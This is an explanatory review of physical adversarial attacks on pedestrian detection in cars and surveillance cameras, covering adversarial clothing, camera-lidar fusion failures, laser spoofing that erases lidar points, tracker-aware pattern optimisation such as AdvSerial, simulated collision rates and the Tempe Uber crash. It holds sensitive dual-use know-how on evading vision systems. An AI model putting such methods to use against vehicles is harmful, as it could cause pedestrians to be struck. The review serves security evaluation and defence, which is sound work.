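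This advantage may not come from keeping the sensors separate. The separate detectors are both YOLOv11, which is newer than the three fused models, and they also missed fewer people in ordinary clothes. The transfer tests, which were digital, also suggest that the particular network matters at least as much as the stage at which fusion happens. Clothing designed to fool the early-fusion detector succeeded against the late-fusion one in 11.2% of cases and against the YOLOv11 pair in 1.0%, but it succeeded against an older late-fusion detector in 96.2% and against a pair of Deformable DETR detectors in 48.6%.

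An attacker can also compute one pattern to fool several detector designs at once. Zhu and colleagues computed one against all four of their main targets, and it succeeded in 76.4% to 99.0% of digital tests on four other detectors that they had not used to compute it.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, made a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on its pattern, which takes up to 50 seconds to appear. They report success rates above 80% in rooms, lifts, shopping centres and streets. They ran separate detectors on the visible and infrared images and did not test a fused system, so the result shows only that one garment can affect both cameras. The visible-light attack was weaker in digital tests, succeeding 38% to 54% of the time on the Inria photographs, compared with 80% to 89% for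 the infrared attack on one of the infrared collections.

In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) propose using differences in emissivity to keep such a pattern stable as the surrounding temperature changes, but they tested the idea only in simulation and on vehicles.

### Fusion that fails with one good sensor

A detector that combines sensors can fail even when one of its inputs is unaltered. In the thermal camera study, adding heat to the scene made two visible-thermal models miss pedestrians even though the visible-light image was unchanged.

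Fusion also depends on the visible and infrared images lining up. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) exploited this by combining a camouflaged patch with a small shift of the target in the infrared image. The detector finds visible evidence in one place and thermal evidence in another, and may not join them into one object. They made the shift by editing the image, which someone in the street could not do, but they argue that differences in exposure time or frame rate can produce a similar mismatch when things move.

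Delayed lidar data can also cause a miss. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in recorded driving scenes, a well-known camera-lidar detector missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in one second, so the delayed data no longer matched the car's surroundings.

### Objects that evade both camera and lidar

Cameras and lidar both respond to an object's shape, so Cao and colleagues (2021) used a program to deform the surface of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. At each step, the program simulated the camera image and lidar readings that the new shape would produce, then adjusted the shape to make the fused system less likely to report an obstacle.

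The researchers tested three kinds of object in 100 recorded driving scenes each, against the fusion methods in Autoware and in Baidu's Apollo. The objects evaded detection more than 90% of the time, and those designed to evade one fusion method also evaded another in about 75% of cases. The researchers then 3D-printed an object and drove a car with a lidar past it, and the lidar's detector missed it in 107 of 108 frames. Their only physical test of camera and lidar together was at miniature scale, where the object evaded detection at 85–90% of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

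These results show that an attacker can fool two different sensors with one object. They apply less directly to pedestrians, because the attacker knew how the fusion method worked internally and could reshape the whole object, whereas a person's body largely fixes the shape that lidar measures. A bulky costume or a carried object might change that shape enough for the attack to work, but the study did not include people.

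The attack did not target radar, but Cao and colleagues argue that a radar-based emergency brake would not reliably prevent the crash, because such systems often failed in tests at the time. In later work, Khan, Islam and Hasan describe objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar together.

### Removing a pedestrian from lidar data

The 2022 attack targets only the lidar and can hide someone wearing ordinary clothes. It exploits the fact that a lidar often keeps only the strongest echo from each direction, and that the software discards echoes that seem to come from right next to the sensor. The attacker uses a laser to send strong false echoes that appear to be very close. The lidar keeps these instead of the pedestrian's echoes, and the software then deletes them, leaving that part of the map empty.

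Cao and colleagues could reliably remove all the points from a sector of about 45 degrees in the output of a common spinning lidar. At ten metres, that sector is nearly eight metres wide, or about two traffic lanes.

To test whether a camera would compensate, they removed points from recorded lidar data of 100 pedestrians whom a detector had found with high confidence, and left the camera images unchanged. The table shows how many of these pedestrians the three fusion models still found.

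| Fusion model | No attack | Half the necessary width removed | Full width removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 4% | 4% |
| AVOD | 80% | 4% | 3% |
| Autoware | 63% | 4% | 0% |

All three models failed almost completely even though the camera image showed the pedestrian clearly. Autoware scored zero because its rule requires a camera box to overlap a lidar box, and the lidar box was gone. Frustum-ConvNet uses the camera image to select a region and then searches the lidar points there. Without points, it probably cannot locate the person in three dimensions. Zhang and colleagues write in their review that a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the lidar data, which would defeat the attack. That holds for a system that brakes on a camera detection alone, but none of these three models worked that way.

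The physical tests were much more limited. A pedestrian who walked in front of a parked car vanished from the lidar data while in the affected sector. With a car moving at 5 km/h, the attack removed at least 90% of an obstacle's points in 92.7% of attempts. The attack weakened with distance and in daylight, and the researchers tested it only up to ten metres. The University of Florida's *Laser attack blinds autonomous vehicles, deleting pedestrians and confusing cars* reports that a simulated car kept accelerating towards the pedestrian it could no longer detect. The simulation assumed that the attack removed every point in the sector, so it shows what a perfect attack would do.

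### Newer lidars

Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable signature. Manufacturers added these features mainly to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but they also make false echoes harder to produce. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, reports that these sensors have different weaknesses from the older ones. In particular, an attacker can flood them with pulses without having to match their timing.

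According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), flooding can remove almost all points across about 80 degrees, compared with 45 degrees in the 2022 study. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated attacks for testing lidar software, accounts for how the share of points removed depends on the width of the targeted sector. The largest published sector is therefore a poor guide to how many points an attack would remove from one pedestrian.

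Flooding fills the data with nearly random points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that software cannot recover the scene from the point cloud alone, because it cannot tell these points from real ones. A car might still detect that a whole sector is noise and slow down. The 2022 attack gives less warning because it leaves an empty space that can look like open road.

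Zhang and colleagues still regard distance, viewing angle and the newer sensors' built-in checks as serious obstacles to such attacks. An attacker also has to keep the laser on a moving sensor, because trackers can compensate for an occasional missed detection.

### How little of this researchers have tested

Much of the argument about fusion rests on a few experiments, as the two reviews show. Zhang and colleagues list 59 attacks on detection or localisation, and researchers evaluated only four of them with sensor fusion in place. Khan, Islam and Hasan found that seven of the 48 studies they reviewed attacked fusion systems, and that fewer interfered with several sensors at once. They counted only 15 studies that included real-world tests, and fewer that covered a range of weather and light.

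An attack that fools a camera's detector will not necessarily make a car with lidar miss the pedestrian, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that fusion makes attacks on a single sensor considerably harder. But Khan, Islam and Hasan found that papers often recommend fusion as a remedy without testing whether it stops the attack they describe. The few published attacks on fusion may make it look more vulnerable than it is, since failed attacks are harder to publish.

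Khan, Islam and Hasan attribute much of the gap to practical difficulties, since researchers need equipment for several sensors, simulators that model all of them realistically, and access to commercial fusion software, which companies seldom grant. Their own demonstration has the same limits. They pasted pedestrians into camera images and added matching clusters of lidar points to show that consistent false data could produce a false pedestrian, but they did not build the laser equipment that such an attack would need.

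### Camera-only and multi-sensor cars

Adding lidar or radar to a car can help against a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern in a way that adding cameras cannot. Extra cameras help if one is dirty or blinded by glare, but they all record the same pattern, so they are likely to fail together. How much lidar or radar helps depends on whether its detections can trigger braking when the cameras miss the pedestrian.

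Lidar also gives an attacker another target, and a camera-only car is immune to lasers that erase lidar points. But if any sensor can trigger braking, an attacker who removes a pedestrian from the lidar data still has to fool the camera, so the multi-sensor car is at worst about as exposed as a camera-only one. It is more exposed only if the attacker can succeed by fooling whichever sensor is easier, which is possible when the sensors have to agree before the car brakes, or when the car uses a learned fusion model that fails if one input is missing, as the models in the 2022 tests did.

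The number of sensors on a car is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to these attacks. A regulator or buyer would learn more by asking whether lidar or radar alone can make the car stop for a person-sized object, and how many false alarms the manufacturer accepts as a result.

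## When a missed detection becomes a collision

Even a car with only cameras may still stop in time when its detector misses a pedestrian in most frames. The tracker fills short gaps between detections, and the car needs to detect the person only once while it still has room to brake. A collision requires the misses to continue, with few interruptions, until the car is too close to stop.

### Where the misses have to fall

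A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a stops within

d = v² / (2a)

At 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) and 6 m/s², this gives about 10 metres. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) simulated a whole driving system at the three speeds in the table, with braking at 6 m/s² (hard) or 3.4 m/s² (gentler). The last two columns show how far the car travels during 6 and 40 camera frames, at 20 frames a second.

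| Speed | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² | At 3.4 m/s² | Travelled in 6 frames | In 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m | 3 m | 22 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m | 4 m | 27 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m | 5 m | 31 m |

These distances do not include how far the car travels before the software and brakes respond. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds about 3 metres at 35 mph.

If the detector first finds the pedestrian when the car is already within its stopping distance, the car still hits them, but at a lower speed. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a from a distance x hits the pedestrian at √(v² − 2ax). From 35 mph, that is about 18 mph if braking starts 15 metres away and 25 mph if it starts at 10 metres. Both count as failures in a collision rate, although the pedestrian's chances are very different.

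Misses inside the stopping distance matter less, because by then the car is either already braking or unable to stop in time. This assumes the car keeps braking once it starts. If the planner released the brakes whenever a track disappeared, a pattern that worked only in the last few metres would also be dangerous.

### What a tracker does with a run of misses

A common type of tracker starts a track when the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes the track when the detector has missed the object in R consecutive frames. Wang and colleagues took H = 4 and R = 6 from Baidu's Apollo, H = 3 and R = 5 from Autoware, and H = 4 and R = 40 from a research paper.

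Suppose the detector misses a tracked pedestrian with probability m in each frame, independently of the other frames. The chance that it misses them in all of the next R frames is

P = m^R

If a detector misses a pedestrian in 90% of frames, and each miss is independent, the chance of missing six frames in a row is 53%, and the chance of missing forty in a row is 1.5%. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) describes a common setup in which an attack must fool the detector in at least 60 consecutive frames to erase an object from the tracker's output. Even if the detector misses the object in 98% of frames, the chance of 60 misses in a row is 30% under the same assumption. The paper argues that attacks with high success rates against detection can therefore leave the tracker's output unchanged.

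These are the chances for one particular run of frames, but a run can start at many points as the car approaches. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 90% of frames, the chance of at least six consecutive misses within a second is 97%, while the chance of at least forty within four seconds is 7%. A shirt that almost always defeats Apollo's setting would therefore usually fail against the research tracker.

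Tracking pedestrians for longer after detection fails can also cause errors. While the detector is missing a pedestrian, the tracker can only extend their last known course. If someone waiting at the kerb steps out during a two-second gap in detection, they can walk nearly three metres while their track stays on the pavement. The car would also keep reacting to people who had already left the road.

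This all assumes that the car is already tracking the pedestrian. If the shirt works from the moment its wearer comes into view, the attack only has to prevent H detections in a row, which is far easier. With misses in 90% of frames and H = 4, the chance that a track starts within four seconds is about 0.7%, whatever R is. With misses in half the frames, it is 48% within one second and 75% within two. A tracker therefore protects well against a pattern that works only some of the time, but poorly against one that works nearly all the time. Trackers that can start a track from a few detections spread over a longer period would do better.

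### Why real misses come in runs

A pattern that hides a pedestrian from the detector in one frame will probably work in the next, because consecutive frames are a twentieth of a second apart and the pedestrian has nearly the same pose, size and lighting in both. In the walking-pace road test described earlier, the detector missed the wearer for 69 frames in a row.

Misses also cluster by distance. Wang and colleagues measured YOLOv3's miss rate at different distances for a person wearing the 2019 adversarial T-shirt pattern.

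| Distance | Frames in which YOLOv3 missed the wearer |
|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 3.8% |
| 15–20 m | 32.2% |
| 20–25 m | 75.7% |
| 25–30 m | 89.8% |
| 30–35 m | 90.5% |
| 35–40 m | 91.5% |
| 40–45 m | 95.1% |

The miss rate averages 60% over these distances, but the misses are concentrated beyond 25 metres, where the rate is at least 90%. At that rate, the chance of six misses in a row is over 50%, compared with about 5% if the average rate applied to every frame. At 10 to 15 metres, the detector almost always finds the wearer. A pattern that works only at close range could have the same average, but the consequences for a moving car would be quite different.

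Some of the distant misses have little to do with the pattern, since detectors often miss small figures anyway.

### Simulated stop signs and pedestrians

Wang and colleagues began with attacks on stop signs, which researchers had studied more than attacks on pedestrian detection. They printed signs carrying patterns from three published attacks, filmed them from the road at distances between 45 and 4 metres, and measured how often each of four detectors found the sign in each distance band. In a driving simulator, they started with perfect detections and randomly deleted some to match the measured rates. A tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers then drove the simulated car using the remaining detections.

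None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the most effective one had an average success rate of 71% against its detector. Under one of the attacks on YOLOv3, for example, the detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 metres. Stopping from 30 mph takes 15 metres, so the tracker picked up the sign while the car had room to stop.

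The 71% also overstates the pattern's effect. It is an average over all distances, and the detector, YOLOv2, never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Its miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged the same way, was 66%, so the pattern added only about 5 percentage points.

Whether violations occur depends on how hard the car brakes. When the researchers reduced the deceleration from 6 to 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, violations occurred under one of the existing attacks in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. At the lower deceleration, the car has to start braking 36 metres away, but beyond 30 metres this detector found an unaltered sign in no more than about half the frames. Some of these violations might therefore have happened without an attack.

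The researchers then recomputed the attacks for the distances at which the car could still stop. Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The earlier attacks had failed partly because nobody had designed them for a moving vehicle, so their failure is weak evidence of what a better-informed attacker could do.

For pedestrians, the researchers compared the 2019 T-shirt pattern with a version recomputed this way. The table shows the share of runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, first for the original pattern and then for the recomputed one.

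| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 10% / 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 60% / 90% |

The collision rate averages 47% with the original pattern and 82% with the recomputed one. Unlike the stop-sign attacks, an existing T-shirt design therefore caused collisions in the standard simulation. The original pattern's results on YOLOv3 follow from how often the detector missed the wearer at each distance. At 25 mph, the car needs 10 metres to stop, and just beyond that distance the detector found the wearer in 96% of frames. At 35 mph, it needs 20 metres, and just beyond that distance the detector missed the wearer in about three-quarters of frames. Averaged over the three detectors, driving at 25 mph instead of 35 mph reduced the collision rate with the original pattern from 80% to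 7%.

The simulation was too simplified for these percentages to be read as crash risks. The simulated car relied on its camera, with no lidar or radar to check the result. The shirts were digitally pasted onto real footage, and the simulator generated detections from the measured rates instead of running the detector on the simulated street. Within each distance band, the simulator also deleted detections independently of one another, which leaves out the frame-to-frame correlation described above. Correlation would produce longer runs of misses, making it easier to lose a track, but also longer runs of detections, making it easier to start one, so the direction of this error is unclear.

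Each figure in the table comes from ten runs. If a car never hits the pedestrian in ten runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as 26% (upper limit at 95% confidence). There were also no reported runs with a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. That missing comparison matters most for YOLOv2, whose detection range may have been too short for the higher speeds even without an attack. Without YOLOv2, the average collision rate is 33% for the original pattern and 82% for the recomputed one.

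The attacker in these tests knew the detector's internals, and all three detectors are now several versions old. The collision rates are therefore outdated, but the effect of speed and distance should carry over to newer detectors.

### Attacks on complete driving agents

Other researchers have used altered scenes to attack complete driving agents, the programs that turn sensor data into steering and braking. Most of these attacks are designed to make the car do something unnecessary, which is the opposite error from missing a pedestrian.

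In the simulation by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues described earlier, two pedestrians walked beside the car with a stop-sign pattern hidden in a picture of a red flower and split across their shirts. They stopped the car in up to five of ten runs. The same flower without the pattern, split in the same way, stopped it in three of ten, and plain shirts stopped it in one of ten. With so few runs, the difference between five stops and three could easily be due to chance, which weakens the evidence that the pattern itself stopped the car.

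The pattern had succeeded in 33% of cases on the detector used to compute it, compared with 0.7% for the flower. Most of that advantage seems to have disappeared when the researchers tested the driving agent. The agent did report pedestrians less often when the two walkers wore the pattern, averaging 1.6 reports per run compared with 4.6 for plain shirts. It stopped for a false sign while missing some detections of the real people, and those misses could have mattered more if it had driven on.

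Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed patches in simulated scenes to make three driving agents stop or leave their lane. Attacks that stopped the car often worked on several agents. Steering attacks were harder because some agents ignore the network's planned path if it points too far from the next point on the GPS route, and steer towards that point instead. This can correct a false turn because the patch cannot affect the route. The route contains no information about pedestrians, so a similar check for a missed person would need another sensor.

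An attacker can also target the driving behaviour directly. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review conducted with people who test driving systems in industry, describes an adversarial T-shirt whose pattern was computed in simulation against an end-to-end driving system. The program adjusted the pattern to change the planned path and the control signals rather than to lower a person-detection score. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues criticise an attack of this kind because the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car. That position keeps the pattern large and in full view, which avoids most of the difficulties of a real street.

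The same review notes that ordinary clothing colours can cause a system to miss a pedestrian partly or entirely, for example when the colours blend into the background. This is a reason to test cars with a variety of plain clothes as well as computed patterns.

### Tests on production cars

The best evidence on how well published attacks work on cars on sale concerns traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular US brands. They used public detectors to compute adversarial patterns, stuck the patterns to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and drove each car past at 5 mph. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when it should have.

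The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, it succeeded in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors the attacker had not used.

One explanation is that three of the four cars keep a detected sign's location in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, then hid it for up to a minute. The cars still registered the sign when driven past the spot. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. When the researchers recalculated earlier results to account for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of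 the detector.

Remembering earlier detections helps much less with pedestrians than with stop signs. A stop sign seen a minute ago is almost certainly still there, but a pedestrian may have walked away or into the road. Object trackers typically keep a lost object for at most three seconds, so we can't use the low success rate of attacks on stop signs to estimate how often an adversarial shirt would work on the same cars.

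One of the two successes came from an attack whose original paper reported a transfer rate of 18.9%. A weak result on public detectors therefore does not guarantee that a particular car is safe.

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested another attack, in which a patch on the road misleads the car's lane-keeping system. In simulation, the car left its lane in less than a second on average, while drivers typically need about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard. The researchers then fed the recorded effects of the attack into a real car, rather than laying the patch in front of it as it moved. The car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, although its automatic emergency braking was on. The experiment concerned steering rather than pedestrian detection, but it shows that emergency braking cannot be relied on to catch every error made elsewhere in the system.

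Tests of pedestrian emergency braking use whole production cars and measure whether they stop. So far, they have produced more evidence about clothing than about attacks. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) gives the full results of the IIHS test in which reflective strips kept two cars from reacting at all. Under the same dim crosswalk lighting, the Honda cut its speed by 95% when the dummy wore white but did not slow at all when the dummy wore a reflective jacket.

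When a car failed to react in repeated runs, either the detector missed the dummy throughout the critical part of the approach or a later step rejected the detections. Scattered misses would not explain the result, because a tracker could have bridged them. The failure was as consistent as an attacker would want, although nobody had optimized the clothing to cause it. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the figure look like separate segments instead of a person.

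Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras. Two of the three also failed with the strips, so at least one car failed to brake even though it had radar. According to IIHS, the Honda had earned the second-highest rating in the ordinary night-time test, where the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers, but that rating did not predict its result with the strips.

The newer test, AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), included a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3. With the dummy in high-visibility clothing, the cars avoided 95% of collisions in daylight, but the results at night were mixed. Neither organisation tested an adversarial pattern, so these results show how sensitive the systems are to clothing but not how easily an attacker could exploit that sensitivity.

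### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Nobody had tried to fool the system. The official US investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The crash is sometimes wrongly described as a failure to detect her.

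| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, by lidar | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continuing along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continuing along the next lane |
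| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's path; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Warning sounds, gradual slowing planned |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

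The car had room to stop for much of this time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was roughly 50 metres away, travelling at about 45 mph, and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. At 1.2 seconds, about 22 metres remained. Full braking on that road could have stopped the car in about 21 metres, but only if the brakes had reached full force at once, and the system was not allowed to brake that hard.

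Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. If the system calculated after the pause that a collision was unavoidable, it would slow gradually and leave any further action to the operator. The operator had been looking down towards a mobile phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving, and the NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection.

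An attack that changed a pedestrian's label from frame to frame might have had a similar effect on this system without hiding the pedestrian. Some of the earliest printed patches worked partly by changing "person" to another class. Such cases are usually counted as missed people in attack success rates, but a well-designed car would still brake for an unknown object in its path. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable.

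The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. An adversarial shirt does not hide its wearer from a human driver. In a car with driver assistance, a collision therefore normally requires the driver to fail as well, but a robotaxi has no driver to act as a backup.

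### Deliberate attacks on public roads

A web search for recorded cases of deliberate evasion attacks on cars on public roads found only research demonstrations and coverage of them. It found no known victim of an adversarial shirt, patch or heat source. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm from AI, includes IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), an article about experiments with altered signs.

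One search cannot rule out a case that appeared only in local news or that a company settled privately. Investigators might also fail to recognise an attack. After a collision, a patterned jacket would look like any other clothing, and a deliberately placed heat source could be gone before the police arrived. Investigators would need the original sensor data, the exact version of the detector, and a reason to test the clothing or the scene to identify the cause. In Tempe, they could reconstruct the system's classifications only because Uber gave them its recorded data.

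## Evasion of surveillance cameras

The 2019 study that introduced printed patches against person detection was about surveillance cameras, and designers still advertise adversarial clothing as protection from these cameras. The detectors are often the same ones that driving researchers use, but a fixed camera's position and purpose change what an attack has to achieve.

### How a fixed camera differs from a car

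A surveillance camera usually hangs above head height and points down. From a camera mounted 5 metres up, the line of sight to the ground slopes down at about 9.5 degrees at a horizontal distance of 30 metres, and at 45 degrees at 5 metres. As a person wearing a print on the chest comes closer, their head and shoulders hide more of it.

A surveillance camera also keeps a person in view for longer than a vehicle's camera does. Someone who walks from 30 metres away to 5 metres at 1.4 metres per second is in view for about 18 seconds, or nearly 450 frames at 25 frames a second. An intruder alarm might need only one confident detection. If a pattern hid its wearer in 99% of frames and the misses were independent, the wearer would have about a 1% chance of getting past the alarm, though real misses come in runs, which raises that chance. A system that follows people across a square is easier to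 defeat, because it needs a fairly continuous series of detections.

Unlike an autonomous vehicle, which must detect a pedestrian in time to brake, most surveillance systems can analyze recorded footage later. An officer who knows roughly when and where to look can find someone wearing an adversarial pattern by eye, and a garish shirt makes that easier. The operator can also run a newer detector on old footage, so a pattern that evaded detection when the footage was recorded may fail a year later. The main protection the clothing can offer is from automatic searches of footage that nobody would otherwise watch.

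A shirt that defeats person detection does not necessarily defeat face recognition, since a program can search an image for faces directly. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises in real life and concluded that purely digital attacks work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition.

### AdvSerial

*AdvSerial*, published in July 2026 by transport researchers at Beihang University, is an attack on roadside pedestrian detectors. A tracker can still follow a person through scattered missed detections, so the researchers looked for a clothing pattern that causes long, unbroken runs of misses. Their program adjusts a single pattern using photographs of people, separate views of a 3D figure in printed clothes, and short clips of that figure moving. The pattern repeats across the garment, and the program joins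 the repeats along lines where the detector is least sensitive, leaving fewer visible seams that a defence could detect.

For the clips, the program minimises a weighted failure rate:

L = 1 − Σ_t w_t s_t / Σ_t w_t

Here s_t is close to 1 if the detector misses the figure in frame t and close to 0 if it detects the figure. The weight w_t grows with the number of consecutive misses just before frame t, so a detection is penalized more if it ends a long run of misses than if it follows another detection.

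A simplified example uses a clip of eight frames and gives each frame a weight of 1 plus the length of the run of undetected frames just before it. One pattern hides the person in frames 1 to 6, and another in frames 1 to 3 and 5 to 7. Both succeed in six of the eight frames, but the first has a loss of 0.28 and the second 0.40, so the program selects the pattern with the single long run. The loss also depends on where the run falls. If the run of six comes at the end of the clip, the loss is only 0.09, because no detection follows it.

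In the physical tests, people wore the printed garments in view of an ordinary security camera, mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images, which the paper gives as 74.8%. The mean confidence score fell from 84.30% in ordinary clothes to 39.38% in the printed garments. The researchers had computed the pattern on the same model, the small version of YOLOv5, so these are white-box results.

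The attack is weaker when the wearer moves. YOLOv5 detected the wearer in 8.73% of frames when standing still and 35.63% when walking, which the paper attributes to limbs covering the print and revealing more of the body's shape. Most people who pass a surveillance camera are walking. Still, the attack hid walkers better than AdvReal's pattern did. YOLOv5 detected walkers wearing that pattern in 57.35% of frames and walkers in ordinary clothes in every frame.

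The runs of missed detections were longer than with earlier patterns, but too short for the wearer to cross a square unnoticed. At a simulated road junction, with YOLOv2 as the detector, the longest run in a sequence was typically about 11 frames (0.4 seconds at 25 frames a second) and never more than about 29 (1.2 seconds). Some trackers lost the wearer for longer, as the next table shows.

| Tracker | Tracking failures, ordinary clothes | Tracking failures, AdvSerial | Longest gap, ordinary clothes | Longest gap, AdvSerial |
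|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.69% | 56.72% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8.46% | 89.46% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | 14.62% | 29.23% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.62% | 6.15% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

The trackers DeepSORT and ByteTrack depend heavily on the detector. QDTrack also compares the appearance of image regions over time, and SiamRPN++ needs no detector once it has an image of the person to follow. An operator who selects a person by hand could therefore probably keep following them with a tracker like SiamRPN++, whatever that person is wearing.

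The attack transfers poorly to the newest detector in the study. Against a pattern computed on YOLOv2, YOLOv8 still detected 63.81% of people and YOLOv12 detected 92.38%. AdvReal's pattern hid only about 7% of people from YOLOv12 in this study, compared with a 70.13% success rate in its own paper. The two papers share several authors, so the difference probably comes from the test images, the camera angle or the detector used to compute the pattern. Neither figure can be taken as a general success rate against YOLOv12.

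*AdvSerial* advises operators to mount cameras at downward angles steeper than 45 degrees, where the wearer's head and shoulders block the print, but its results support this only weakly. In one simulation the attack succeeded almost every time up to 60 degrees, and the rate fell to 57.3% only between 80 and 90 degrees. Two older patterns succeeded more often at those steepest angles because their texture remains visible on the shoulders. A camera mounted 5 metres up and angled down at 80 degrees also points at a spot less than a metre from its pole.

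A second simulation, with the camera fixed at 60 degrees, gave much lower rates. Five versions of the pattern hid the figure in 29% to 46% of images on a sunny day, compared with 6% without a pattern, and in 54% to 79% on a clear night, compared with 31%. The paper's advice to use several cameras with overlapping views has better support, because in the physical tests the patterns computed on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 almost stopped working from some directions behind the wearer, where a second camera might be.

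### Cameras that warn vehicles or control crossings

Some fixed cameras must detect people in time for traffic to respond. A roadside camera can warn approaching vehicles about someone beyond a bend, and a crossing can keep traffic at a red light while its camera detects a person on the road. If the detector misses the person, vehicles get no warning or the light changes too early.

Suppose a crossing signal lets traffic go after two seconds without detecting a pedestrian. A pedestrian needs about ten seconds to cross 14 metres of road, and a three-second gap in detection, like the longest one with DeepSORT, would let traffic go while they were still on the road. Engineers can guard against this with a fixed minimum crossing time, and approaching drivers may still see the pedestrian. *AdvSerial* tested detectors and trackers but no warning system or traffic signal, so the danger at real crossings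 is an inference.

A wearer usually can't tell from the pavement whether a camera feeds a police database or a traffic light.

### The dispute over privacy clothing

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt in response to the city's first police-run object recognition cameras, near the Kottbusser Tor underground station. He objects that such cameras can detect someone lying on the ground, which could lead the police to homeless people. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes holding the shirt in front of himself and watching YOLO's "person" box disappear. Weckert does not claim that the shirt works on the Berlin cameras, because the police have not said which software they use. He plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO.

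Long and colleagues also present their heat-activated T-shirt as privacy protection, arguing that surveillance systems record people's faces and gaits without consent. Several of them work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, which may also have military uses for clothing that hides people from cameras.

*AdvSerial*, by contrast, calls such attacks a direct threat to the reliable operation of transport infrastructure. Operators and police mostly defend the cameras as a way to fight crime. According to Tim Cushing of Techdirt, police and Flock Safety, a large US supplier of licence plate readers, say the cameras catch car thieves, wanted felons and sex offenders. Cushing disputes this defence, and writes that police have used the cameras to track women seeking abortions and to keep tabs on former wives. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, adds that some searches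 mention a target's race or signs of political affiliation.

In 2023, when the Italian label Cap_able was selling adversarial clothes, the face recognition company NtechLab said that its technology worked anyway, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. If so, the clothes neither obstruct the police nor protect the wearer. The crime and privacy arguments both depend on the clothes working against the cameras actually in use, and the public evidence that they do is poor.

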